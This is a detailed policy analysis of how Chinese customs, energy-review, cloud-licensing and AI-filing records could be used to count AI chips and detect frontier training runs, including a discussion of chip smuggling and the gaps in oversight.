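The effect of the port checks on the grey market is hard to measure. Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report* expected them to hurt resellers and the underground workshops that repair hundreds of accelerators a month. One person told Reuters that by the end of October 2026 sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Tighter border checks could explain the increase, but so could rising demand.

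Some smuggling seems to have continued. An American indictment from September 2026 accuses Greg Lui, head of a computer company, of a scheme that ran from October 2023 to August 2026, according to ITHome's *英伟达 AI 芯片走私案嫌疑人被捕，涉案金额超 3 亿美元*. If the dates are right, the scheme continued for almost a year after the inspections began.

### The H200 at the border

In January 2026, customs told its agents that Nvidia's H200 was not permitted to enter China, Reuters reported in The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted*. A week earlier, officials had asked some companies to halt their H200 orders, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*. Reuters' sources had heard no reason for the customs order and didn't know whether it was a formal ban or a temporary measure. Reuters couldn't establish whether it covered existing orders.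 Customs, MIIT and the NDRC did not respond to its questions.

Beijing relaxed the policy in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. The NDRC approves each purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), and most of the chips each company may buy under its US licence must stay outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. Two people told Reuters that by early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission. Those 600,000 would be enough for about 18 clusters, each large enough for a frontier training run.

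On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). She gave no reason (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). As of December 2026 no ministry has published the January instruction or announced its withdrawal.

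The state should have unusually good records of the approved H200s. The NDRC knows the buyer and the number it approved, and customs can check both against the declaration. Some chips still escape this system, according to three people who told Reuters that small quantities had entered through intermediaries and indirect routes.

### Could customs list the accelerators?

If Beijing ordered a list, officials could take every declaration since 2022 under the headings for computers, parts and chips, and search the specifications for model names. Price per kilogram would help them spot AI servers in entries that name no model. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $264,108 it costs about $2,000 per kilogram, compared with $400 for a 25-kilogram server priced at $10,000. Officials could then group the suspicious entries by importer and visit the largest importers.

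Outsiders have done a small version of this search with much poorer data. At the usual price of a server, the 50 shipments that C4ADS found come to about 400 chips, well under 1% of the estimated smuggled total. C4ADS identified two companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, as the main importers in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* adds that Profit New did $8.7 million of trade in one day in March 2025, and that some valuable shipments were recorded with suspiciously round prices or with no weight or freight cost.

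Chinese customs could do far better with complete declarations, company codes and the power to demand contracts, though how much better depends mainly on whether importers told the truth.

American cases show how badly shipping papers can misdescribe chips. In Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation into at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, an undercover agent saw people relabel Nvidia processors with the invented brand "Sandkayan". The shipping papers called them adapters and controllers, according to UDN's *將逾50億元輝達晶片輸中 美檢方揭走私集團手法*. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Searching Chinese customs records by chip model would miss such goods if the Chinese declaration repeated the false name.

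But the papers in this case were written to deceive American officials. A Chinese importer had much less reason to lie to Chinese customs before autumn 2025, because an honest declaration broke no Chinese rule. Understating the price didn't save tax either if the importer resold the goods with a proper invoice. A trader who declares a 2-million-yuan server at 200,000 yuan pays 26,000 yuan of value-added tax at the border instead of 260,000, but owes the missing 234,000 when he sells the server at full price.

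The inspections gave importers a reason to declare H100s as something else if they expect officers to stop correctly labelled ones. Declarations from before September 2025 are therefore probably more truthful than later ones.

Shipping through Hong Kong also hides part of the route. The city is a separate customs territory, so goods stored there don't appear in mainland import records until they cross the border. If a Hong Kong company buys the servers and resells them, the mainland importer correctly lists Hong Kong, not Malaysia, as the place of dispatch. In the Lui case, prosecutors say 92 servers went through Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong to a company in Hangzhou.

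Heavy traffic at that border also helps smugglers with good paperwork. Shenzhen customs uses software to read scans of vehicles and containers, and has released 156,000 of them within seconds, according to *深圳海关三年查获走私行为立案1.9万余起* (王, 2026). Customs opened about 19,000 smuggling cases over three years, in addition to more than 1,800 criminal ones, but the published figures don't show how many involved chips.

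To trace hardware already in China, officials have to look beyond the customs declaration. Customs can generally audit an importer's books for three years after releasing the goods, so for most 2023 imports that period ends by the end of 2026. After that, officials would need help from the tax authority or answers from the companies.

Customs could probably list most foreign accelerators by arrival date and first importer, because companies with US-approved chips had little reason to hide them and many smuggled chips seem to have entered with customs declarations. But even if officials found every legally bought or Chinese-made chip and half of the smuggled ones, they would miss about 330,000 of 1.9 million H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's central estimates, enough for ten frontier clusters.

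Newly imported chips would be easier to register than those already in China. In Announcement No. 9 of 2026, issued in January, customs ordered exporters of dredgers to state each ship's type, digging depth and, for some types, hopper capacity or engine power. A similar notice could require importers to state the model, quantity and serial numbers of the accelerators in every server, but it would not help locate chips that had arrived earlier.

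## Data-centre approvals, energy reviews and hub siting

AI chips need a building with enough power and cooling to run them. A Chinese company that builds one deals with planning, land, energy and grid offices, whose files stay useful long after customs records are out of date. A cluster for a frontier training run, at about 45 megawatts, is too big for these offices to miss. But they collect far more information about electricity than about chips.

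### The steps of an approval

A private company planning a data centre usually starts by filing the investment on an online platform. Under a State Council regulation in force since 2017, it gives its identity, the project's name, site, scale and content, and the total cost, and declares that the project fits industrial policy. Government-funded projects need formal approval instead.

| Step | What the company declares | Who receives it | Chip type or number |
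|---|---|---|---|
| Investment filing | Owner, site, scale, content, cost | Usually the city or county planning office | No set field, though companies can name chips under "content" |
| Energy review | Annual energy use, main equipment, meters | County, city or province, depending on size | No set field, though servers may appear as equipment |
| Land | Plot, permitted use, floor area | City or county land office | Not required |
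| Grid connection | Capacity and voltage | Grid company | Not required |
| Place in a national hub | Location, efficiency, share of green power | Provincial government and NDRC | No general requirement |

The land, grid and hub rows are inferences from general practice. A company that rents space in an existing hall skips the land step, but it may still need an energy review. Under Shaanxi province's rules, a project that consists only of buying equipment starts when the machines arrive and installation begins, so filling an empty hall with servers can count as a separate project.

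### What the energy review records

The energy review produces the most detailed file. The NDRC's Order No. 31, in force since 1 September 2025, bars companies from starting construction until they pass the review, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). UNEP's *Decree of the National Development and Reform Commission* shows that the order also covers expansions and upgrades.

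Provinces write their own detailed versions. Inner Mongolia's rules, which took effect on the same day, assign each project to a level of government by its annual energy use in tonnes of coal equivalent, the amount of coal that contains the same energy. The table converts those thresholds into numbers of H100 chips, using the national rate of 0.1229 kilograms of coal per kilowatt-hour and assuming each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts all year.

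| Annual energy use (tonnes of coal equivalent) | Reviewer | Steady load | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | None; the company files a short declaration | Under 0.9 MW | Under 660 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | County | 0.9 to 4.6 MW | 660 to 3,300 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | City | 4.6 to 9.3 MW | 3,300 to 6,600 |
| Over 10,000 | Region | Over 9.3 MW | Over 6,600 |
| Over 500,000, in sectors the NDRC designates | NDRC in Beijing | Over about 190 MW | Over about 136,000 |

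The last row uses a higher rate, roughly 0.3 kilograms, because officials at that level may count the coal that power stations burn to produce the electricity. A frontier cluster of 45 megawatts uses about 48,000 tonnes a year, so the regional government, not Beijing, would review it. Under a draft from Zhejiang province, cities there would review projects between 10,000 and 50,000 tonnes and send the province a copy of their decision.

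The company's report has to cover the site's layout, energy-using equipment, meters and expected consumption. Inner Mongolia's rules do not mention chips. A reviewer would probably see a list of servers, but a company could enter 4,000 AI servers of 10 kilowatts each without naming the processors' manufacturer.

When the building is ready, the company checks the equipment and meters against the report and files the result within 20 working days. Officials then inspect a random sample of projects. In late 2025 the Beijing city planners examined at least two data-centre projects this way and found no violations, according to 北京市发展和改革委员会's *2025年第四季度固定资产投资项目节能审查双随机执法检查结果*. They did the checks online, which is unlikely to show what is inside a server. Shanghai's inspectors, who check energy efficiency, have a wider list for 2026. The sites named by 上海市经济和信息化委员会 include a Tencent centre for AI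 computing.

Inner Mongolia's rules give officials some control over a site after it opens. If the site uses over 10% more energy than its review approved, they can order the operator to correct this and penalise it if it doesn't. On a 45-megawatt site, the 10% margin would power about 3,200 H100s. A company that changes its main energy-using equipment during construction must also apply for permission. Replacing one generation of chips with another might count as such a change, but the rules leave that to the reviewer.

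Some projects have to file less paperwork. Where a local government has already reviewed a whole industrial zone, companies inside it can promise to comply instead of going through the full procedure. Projects that involve state secrets need neither the energy report nor the short declaration, so a classified military cluster could be missing from the civilian records altogether. Splitting a project into smaller ones to avoid review is illegal, and officials can revoke the approval if they discover it.

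### The national hubs

The NDRC and three other agencies launched the "East Data, West Computing" programme in February 2022, which steers data centres towards eight national hubs. Four are near the big eastern and south-western markets (Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area and Chengdu-Chongqing). The others are Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, where land and power are cheaper. Central agencies approved the plan for each hub, so Beijing knows more about what is being built there than elsewhere.

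A new data centre in a hub must also draw more than 80% of its electricity from green sources, a target whose official wording has changed from "strive for" to "ensure", according to 大公国际, a credit-rating agency. Operators must prove compliance with power contracts or certificates, which give officials another measure of each site's consumption. Electricity use for computing in the eight hubs has grown by an average of about 39.5% a year over the past three years, and by 66.5% in Inner Mongolia, according to a National Energy Administration report that People's Daily summarised in May 2026.

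Companies can build outside the hubs. The programme's guidelines of December 2023 aimed to put at least 60% of new compute in the hubs by the end of 2025. Companies also build in Xinjiang and Qinghai, two western regions that aren't hubs but have plenty of solar and wind power. In June 2026 the hub city of Chongqing adopted a plan to support companies that build clusters of 10,000 cards at a "Chongqing (Xinjiang)" computing base and send the capacity to users in Chongqing. At the national level, four central agencies agreed in May 2026 to plan computing sites together with large new-energy bases, according to GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026).

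### Identifiers and a national compute network

Approval files describe what a company intended to build, and MIIT is creating a system to track what it runs. Its 2025 interconnection plan calls for one national set of identifiers, coded by owner, industry, location, type and specification. The ministry wanted the leading companies' "public" compute in the system by 2026 and most of the country's by 2028.

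MIIT's construction scheme for the system, which Shanghai passed on to local companies in 2026, explains how it works:

1. A supplier registers with a regional or industry service centre and obtains an identifier, which goes on file with a national node.
2. A company that resells compute registers separately to qualify as a reseller.
3. A user submits a request, and the centre searches for suitable capacity.
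4. Gateways collect live data from suppliers, platforms, scheduling systems and applications and pass it to the national node.

The provincial communications administrations, which are MIIT's local branches, run the identifier and monitoring systems as regulators. If every supplier joined, the ministry would have a single database of owners, locations, specifications and some information on use. No approval file contains all of this. The national node already exists, according to a Shanghai notice from 2026.

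But the system covers only "public" compute, which appears to mean compute that a company offers to others, whoever owns it. A laboratory that trains on its own chips could therefore stay outside. Joining also still depends partly on consent. Shanghai's data bureau invited suppliers to apply by 15 June 2026, and applicants had to promise to report the type and scale of their compute. Adding up the identifiers could also count the same chip twice, because MIIT's plan allows codes for virtual machines and software interfaces as well as for hardware. MIIT's commentary on the plan presents the network as a way to match supply with demand and make compute as easy to use as water or electricity, which helps to explain why the design favours capacity on sale.

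### How the official totals come about

MIIT and the National Data Administration each publish national totals for AI compute. MIIT's figures rose from 788 EFLOPS in mid-2025 to 1,882 in March 2026 and 2,185 in June. The National Data Administration reported 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, according to Global Times.

| Period | Added, in EFLOPS | Added per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 802 | 401 |
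| January to March 2026 | 292 | 292 |
| April to June 2026 | 303 | 303 |

China's reported AI compute doubled in the second half of 2025, but some of that increase may reflect better counting. The spring 2025 survey had just finished, provinces were connecting to MIIT's platform, and the December figure comes from a different agency. The totals don't distinguish new chips from existing chips that officials had only just found.

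The capacity figures come from operators, through surveys and the monitoring platforms, and operators have some freedom in how they calculate them. A chip's speed depends on the length of the numbers it handles. Shenzhen's city government (深圳市) set its compute targets for 2025 in 32-bit operations for general computing, 16-bit for AI and 64-bit for supercomputers. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so an operator who used the 8-bit figure would about double its reported capacity.

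Local totals have the same weakness. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, had more than 125,000 PFLOPS by mid-2026, 96% of it for AI, according to 廉 (2026) in the national statistics bureau's newspaper. On paper, that equals nearly four frontier clusters, but the total doesn't show whether the city has a few large clusters or many small ones, or whose chips they contain.

A more useful official count for finding frontier training comes from the energy administration, which reported that China had 42 clusters of roughly 10,000 cards or more at the end of 2025. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so almost any site capable of a frontier run should be among the 42. Somebody in the government, or a contractor, must have a list of these clusters, although it may come from operators' own announcements.

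### The 115,000 chips planned for the western desert

The best public evidence of what approval files contain comes from a July 2025 Bloomberg investigation of investment approvals, tenders and company filings from Xinjiang and Qinghai. Local governments there approved 39 data centres in the last quarter of 2024 that were to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. The Decoder reported that the plans were for H100s and H200s, which US rules barred from China at the time.

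RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that most of the chips were meant for one state-backed compound. 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* gives a figure of about 80,500 for Yiwu County, in the Xinjiang part of the Gobi Desert, which is enough for two frontier training runs at once. Nyocor, a Tianjin energy company, planned 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s in total, starting with 250 servers.

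These documents show that local officials approved projects whose papers openly specified banned American chips, at a time when Chinese rules gave the companies no reason to hide them. Reporters from a foreign news agency worked this out from documents, without needing to open a server or trace a shipment. A ministry with the full files could have done it faster and for every province.

It is less certain whether anyone in Beijing looked. Xinjiang was still consulting on its own version of the energy-review rules in mid-2026. Under Inner Mongolia's thresholds, a county would review Nyocor's first phase, which would use about 3,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, and a city would review the full project. Even if all 80,500 chips in Yiwu counted as one project, they would draw about 113 megawatts, well below the roughly 190 that would require NDRC review. A central official would therefore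 have had to search the local files to notice the pattern.

The documents are much weaker as evidence of chips. KrASIA's *China plans vast AI buildout in Xinjiang* (2025) reported that they gave no clear account of where the hardware would come from, and American officials doubted that Chinese companies could obtain so many banned processors. Developers also have reasons to exaggerate, because filing costs almost nothing and a plan for thousands of H100s looks better than a plan for an empty hall when a company wants cheap land, a power quota or a subsidy.

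Bloomberg confirmed a building site outside Yiwu, but construction doesn't prove that the chips arrived. None of these accounts establishes how many of the 39 projects opened or which chips they use. The 2026 Chongqing plan is evidence only that officials still want large clusters in Xinjiang. Local governments should know more by now. Inner Mongolia cancels an energy approval if the company hasn't begun building within two years, and under a similar rule any approval from late 2024 that didn't lead to construction would expire by the end of 2026.

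### The order on state-funded data centres

In autumn 2025 the central government told new data-centre projects that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along, according to investingLive's *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres* (2025). The government did not publish the order.

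To enforce it, officials needed facts that the approval process doesn't routinely collect:

- **Funding.** "Any state funds" could include a city subsidy or a stake held by a state-owned company. Finance bureaus and local planning offices have most of these records, but in separate files.
- **Progress.** Someone has to decide whether 30% refers to money spent, floors built or servers installed. The choice matters because chips are the largest cost and arrive late, so a nearly finished building can be far below 30% by spending.
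- **Chips.** Officials need the maker of every accelerator already in the hall and every one on order. Purchase contracts would show this, and so would a visit.

It is plausible that the order drew on the national survey of March 2025, which asked for the Chinese share of chips even at unfinished sites, but no published evidence connects the two. Officials could also have relied on companies to report themselves, since an owner who wants more state money has a strong reason to comply.

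The order may have applied to the Yiwu compound, which had state backing, if it was still at an early stage. It did not cover private companies that build without public money, which include some of the most likely buyers of smuggled chips. It also gave owners of mixed projects a reason to hide details they had earlier disclosed, such as the H100s a developer might have named in a 2024 filing. These files, like customs declarations, have probably become less truthful since autumn 2025.

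### Electricity as a stand-in for compute

Officials who can't trust a company's list of chips might still be able to rely on its electricity records, because the grid company bills for every kilowatt-hour. How well this works depends on the scale at which they examine electricity use.

National electricity totals are nearly useless for this purpose. Computing centres used 170 terawatt-hours in 2025 according to the energy administration's report, while a Chinese broker's report, *算电协同纳入国家战略，算力斜率陡峭、AI 电力需求高增* (2026), gives 193.3 for data centres. Different definitions may explain the gap of 23 terawatt-hours. All the AI compute that China reported at the end of 2025, about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, would use only about 20 terawatt-hours a year if it were all H100s running at full power. The real figure is probably higher because older and Chinese chips need more electricity for the same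 work, but a single frontier cluster would still be too small to detect, given the difference between the two totals.

A site's electricity supply sets only a loose upper limit on its compute. By Nvidia's ratings, a 45-megawatt site filled with A100s, a chip from 2020, would be as fast as about 16,000 H100s. The same site filled with B200s, from the newer Blackwell generation, would be as fast as about 58,000.

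A 45-megawatt campus may serve shopping sites, store video and train models in neighbouring halls that share one electricity meter. AI servers need far more power per rack and often liquid cooling, so an energy report that describes the cooling system would help a reviewer tell the AI halls from the others. Power use over the day also helps, because demand from users usually falls at night while a long training run keeps drawing power. Neither clue works well at a cloud company with hundreds of tenants. Some sites also take power straight from a nearby wind or solar farm, so officials would need readings from that private line as well as from the grid.

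A company files only a declaration for a site below 1,000 tonnes of coal equivalent, and it would take about 50 sites of that size to match the frontier cluster. Shanghai's energy inspections cover only sites with at least 800 racks, which excludes those with fewer than about 1,600 H100s. A developer who split a frontier run across small sites would escape most reviews, but slow links between the sites would hamper training. Small sites therefore matter more for counting chips than for finding frontier training, and smuggled chips held by many small owners fall below these thresholds.

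**Idle capacity.** China's standard racks could draw about 38 gigawatts at full rated power. This estimate assumes 10.85 million racks, the mid-2025 total, at 2.5 kilowatts each, plus the official national average for cooling and other overheads. The 170 terawatt-hours used in 2025 average out to 19 gigawatts, half that amount. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, told China Securities Journal in 2026 that most customers, apart from foundation-model developers, rarely use more than 20% of their processors' capacity in a single line of business. He compared them to someone who hires a car for a month and drives it for two or three days.

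Idle chips make it hard to estimate a site's chip count from its electricity use, because they draw much less power than busy ones. Suppose an idle server draws a quarter of its peak power. A site that uses 18 megawatts could then have 12,900 H100s, all busy, or 32,500 with a fifth of them busy. In the second case, the site could begin a frontier training run next week, and officials who had assumed from its electricity bill that every chip was busy would have missed more than half of them.

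**Inflated plans.** Approved capacity, by contrast, overstates actual use because companies request power they may never need. An official who compared approved power with metered power at each site would find both the empty halls and the ones worth visiting. Inner Mongolia already has the data for this comparison, though it collects them to meet energy and carbon targets. Its rules require local governments to record approved projects on a regional platform and to collect consumption data from those in operation.

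## Cloud licences and real-name rules for rented compute

Electricity records rarely separate a data centre's tenants, but the company that rents chips to them has to bill each one. Chinese law requires most such companies to hold a telecoms licence, check who their customers are and keep logs.

### The licence

China treats renting out servers as a telecoms business. The internet data centre entry in the official catalogue of telecoms services covers both space for a customer's own machines and rental of the operator's. It also includes cloud computing, under the name "internet resource collaboration", according to *风起“云”涌，互联网数据中心（IDC）不可不说的“秘密”（一）*, a guide by the law firm Han Kun. A company that operates in one province applies for a licence to that province's communications administration, and one that operates in several applies to MIIT, according to Han Kun's *风起“云”涌，互联网数据中心（IDC）不可不说的“秘密”（二）*.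 The operator must stay within the services and places listed on its licence.

MIIT's 2017 licensing rules require licence holders to report every year on their business, networks, staff, service quality and security measures. None of these categories covers chips or individual customers. But holders must also report any other information the licensing office asks for, so MIIT could probably demand the names of large tenants without a new rule.

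In 2012 MIIT also told licence holders to install an information-security system that regulators can use. It holds access logs and basic data on halls, customers and internet addresses. The ministry wanted the system for finding illegal websites, so officials have little reason to look at a training cluster that hosts no website.

### Who rents out accelerators

Compute lessors own chips and servers but usually don't build data centres, according to the brokerage 东吴证券 (2026). They rent them out by the month or year, mainly to large cloud providers and leading model developers. The owner of the building may therefore know only about the racks and the power.

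The catalogue's wording seems to cover a lessor that keeps servers in a rented hall and sells access to them, so that lessor would need a licence. If the lessor instead rents out the servers and delivers them to the customer's building, the deal looks more like an ordinary equipment lease, which needs no telecoms licence.

Some companies have also sold hosting without a licence or under somebody else's. In January 2017 MIIT began a campaign against unlicensed operators, repeated sub-letting, and licence holders that lent out their licences or network resources and called it technical cooperation. The campaign covered hosting and bandwidth, and nobody has published a count of unlicensed chip lessors today. Relying on a partner's licence can be lawful. For example, licensed Chinese companies operate the mainland cloud regions of Amazon and Microsoft.

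The rental market is becoming concentrated, which should help officials monitor it. 环球网 (2026) quotes a forecast that the five largest firms will hold more than 60% of the market in 2026. The leading group includes the big cloud companies and specialists such as Sharetronic and Litong Electronics. Litong's 2025 profit was nearly twelve times its 2024 profit, but it warned investors that it depends on a few customers and that a cut in chip supplies would hurt it. If most of the market belongs to a handful of companies with a few large tenants each, a ministry could learn a lot by questioning those companies. Small lessors, who are more likely to hold smuggled chips, would take far longer to find.

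### Identity checks and logs

The Cybersecurity Law is the best-known source of China's real-name rules. Its amended version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Article 26 requires companies to obtain a customer's true identity before they provide network access, domain names, phone lines, messaging or publishing services. That list does not include compute rental in the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). A cloud account that comes with an internet connection probably counts as network access, but it is less clear whether a cluster reached over a private line does.

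A later law, the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, closes most of this gap. In force since December 2022, it explicitly requires identity checks for server hosting and cloud services. The check normally covers a business customer's licence, its contact person and the 18-character code that every registered Chinese organisation has.

Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to record the state of their networks and any security incidents, and to keep the logs for at least six months. It doesn't specifically require them to log chip-hours or the load on each processor. Accounting rules require companies to keep vouchers, including operators' bills, for 30 years.

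Officials can obtain these records in several ways, each with its own limits:

- Under Article 30, operators must give technical support to the police and state security agencies when they protect national security or investigate crimes.
- Article 51 requires operators to cooperate with lawful inspections by the CAC and other departments.
- Article 32 says that departments may use what they learn through cybersecurity work only to protect cybersecurity.

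The last of these could be awkward for an agency that wanted to enforce a limit on training, because the agency would have to argue that the size of a training run is a cybersecurity matter. The 2025 amendment may help that argument, since the new Article 20 puts AI risk monitoring into the same law as support for building compute.

The fines are small compared with the value of a large lease. An operator that refuses to correct its identity checks faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, although officials can also suspend its business or revoke its licence. Under the old law, officials first responded to missing logs with a correction order and a warning, as Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* explains. They can now add a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan at that stage.

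### A rental of 4,000 H100s

If a developer rents 4,000 H100s (500 eight-chip servers) for 90 days, the provider bills 8.64 million chip-hours and the cluster draws about 5.6 megawatts at full load, including cooling. At 40% utilisation, the cluster does about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP over the lease, an eighth of a 10^26 FLOP frontier run. The lease would have to last two years to match that run, and by then the operator could lawfully have deleted three-quarters of the logs.

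The table shows who would know what. The entries for the provider and for requests are inferences from ordinary business practice and the laws above.

| Subject | Provider's own records | Sent to officials by default | Available on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Company name and code, contact, payments | Basic customer data in the 2012 security system | Contract, identity papers, bank details |
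| Chips | Model, number, rack | Site totals, through surveys and monitoring | Asset list, perhaps serial numbers |
| Hours | Dates of the lease, chip-hours billed | Nothing known at national level | Bills and invoices |
| Power | Readings by rack or server | Site totals only | Detailed readings, if the provider keeps them |
| Network traffic | Addresses and volumes; internal traffic if it runs the switches | Internet addresses | Logs from the past six months |
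| Purpose | Whatever the customer has said | Nothing known at national level | A statement from the customer |

Shanghai's notice for the 2025 national survey went to cloud companies as well as data-centre operators, but the items it listed did not include customers. MIIT's January 2026 notice on automated monitoring also covers "key" compute companies, but its published summary refers to resource data without making clear whether that includes data on customers.

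### Xiamen's daily customer reports

One city has gone much further. Xiamen, a port in south-east China, issued a technical specification in November 2025 for compute centres that connect to its scheduling platform. The centres' computers send the city a daily report in a fixed format:

- for every accelerator, an ID number, its server, its brand, model and rated speed;
- for every customer, its name, organisation code and industry;
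- the capacity each customer rents, split into Chinese and Nvidia chips;
- 24 hourly readings per customer of processor load, memory, storage and network use.

A separate part of the specification covers contracts and includes a table of codes for the customer's application. These codes are the closest thing in any known Chinese system to a record of what rented chips are used for.

In the 4,000-chip example, Xiamen would receive the developer's name and its rented Nvidia capacity, about 3,960 PFLOPS, every day. The capacity figure would be the same whether the chips were busy or idle. The platform's general usage rate doesn't distinguish busy chips from idle ones either, because the specification defines it as the share of capacity that the centre has allocated.

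The hourly readings come closer to measuring the compute used, but processor load usually means the share of time in which a chip is doing anything at all. A chip can show 95% while sustaining 40% of its peak speed. An official who multiplied rated speed by a load of 95% would get 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP for the 90 days, about 2.4 times the true amount. That estimate would be good enough to spot a frontier run but much too inaccurate to enforce a precise cap.

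The daily customer records also have no field that links a tenant to particular servers. If a centre has several tenants, the city can see how much each one rents but not whether a tenant's chips sit together in one cluster. The specification sets the pool type to "public", so it seems to concern compute on sale to others. The specification doesn't by itself legally oblige centres to connect, and no published document shows that Xiamen forwards customer records to Beijing.

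### Is the job training, and for which model?

A provider can often guess that a customer is training a model, because hundreds of servers send each other heavy traffic in the same rhythm for weeks and send little to the outside world. Power use rises and falls in step. A chatbot service instead handles many small messages from outside. Some kinds of training show both patterns, because a model that learns by trial and error spends much of its time producing answers. Scientific simulations can also resemble training.

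How much access a provider has depends on the contract. A one-month rental contract from 2025 between a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen and a Beijing company makes the lessor responsible for restarting the servers, installing patches and upgrading software. A lessor with those duties would normally have administrator rights, which might let it see which programs are running, though it might not learn the model's name. A finished model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a transfer of that size would suggest how large the model is, even if it were encrypted.

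Local officials can learn more directly what rented compute is used for when they subsidise it. Shenzhen offers "training vouchers" worth up to 500 million yuan a year, according to the reporters Xu Linyan and Liu Xiaoyi. Companies, universities and research institutes that rent compute to train large models can recover up to half the contract value, capped at 10 million yuan. To pay the right applicants, the city has to see evidence of the contract and its purpose. At an assumed price of 15 yuan per chip-hour, the 90-day lease would cost about 130 million yuan, and the subsidy would cover 8% of it. That is enough to attract a start-up but probably not a company that wants to keep its training secret. In its 2026 call for partners on a compute platform, Shanghai similarly asks prospective users for definite research or deployment plans.

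### Where customer records fail

In a bare-metal lease, the provider rents out whole servers without its own software on them, and the tenant controls the operating system. The provider can still count the servers, measure their power use and, if it runs the switches, watch traffic between them, but it generally can't see what programs the tenant runs. Large training customers have good reason to prefer bare-metal leases, because extra layers of software can slow communication between chips.

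When a lessor rents chips to a cloud provider that sub-lets them to a developer, the lessor's customer list shows the cloud provider, and the developer appears only in the provider's records. If both companies report to a platform like Xiamen's, the same chips could also appear twice. An official would need every contract in the chain to identify the developer, and one unlicensed intermediary could be enough to leave a gap.

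A company that trains on its own chips has no customer to identify and sells no telecoms service. It must keep network logs like any other operator, but no outside company bills it for chip-hours. 环球网 reports that large Chinese internet companies commonly build their own capacity, so some of the most likely sites for a frontier training run fall outside the licence and real-name rules. To learn about a run there, officials would have to ask the developer or use the energy and survey records.

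An organisation code identifies the company that signs the contract, which may not be the one that trains the model. Eight subsidiaries of one developer could each rent about 4,000 H100s in the same hall, giving the developer a frontier cluster that the records would show as eight medium-sized tenants. China's company register lists shareholders, so an official could quickly link ordinary subsidiaries. The register is less useful if one company controls another through contracts instead of shares, as is common among Chinese internet companies, or if a friendly firm rents the chips on the developer's behalf.

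Renting abroad adds another gap, since the Cybersecurity Law covers networks within mainland China and the foreign provider usually owes Chinese regulators nothing.

### Reporting large customers

No known published national rule in China requires cloud companies to report customers who use more than a set number of chips or amount of computation. Xiamen's platform records every customer of the centres connected to it, so it needs no threshold. Elsewhere, officials would have to ask the provider about its customers.

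In January 2024 BIS proposed a similar rule for foreign customers of American cloud providers. Providers would have had to verify these customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, along with the estimated number of operations, the expected dates of the run and the type of accelerator. Providers would have had 15 days to file. They would also have had to obtain reports from foreign resellers, which would have dealt with part of the sub-letting problem.

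The draft left BIS to define which models counted. Until it did, the test in President Biden's AI order of October 2023 applied, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in one data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that size takes about 100,000 H100s. A developer could have completed a 10^26-operation run in 90 days on 32,500 H100s, too few to meet the cluster condition.

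BIS had not finalised the draft when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and is not known to have done so since. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks, which rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. The remote-access rule of November 2026 instead requires licences for chips going to certain foreign data centres.

Chinese providers already carry out the identity checks that the American draft would have introduced. They would need to add the number of operations, the dates and the purpose of the run. MIIT could start by asking for these in the annual licence report.

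## The generative AI filing system

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents but often not which model the customer is training. The CAC, by contrast, requires any company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public to submit a file on the service and let officials test it. The CAC built this system to control the content that chatbots produce, and its published requirements contain almost nothing about the computing behind the chatbots.

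### Who has to file

The CAC and six other agencies, including the NDRC and MIIT, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The rules took effect on 15 August, according to China Daily. Providers must assess their service and file it before launch, according to the law firm Covington (2023). The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", as Bit Wise translates the phrase in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise is a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the system in 2024.

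An older rule on internet services defines the phrase broadly enough to cover almost any public chatbot. According to 李 and 徐 in *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, the definition includes forums, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and anything else that gives the public a channel for opinion or could move people to act.

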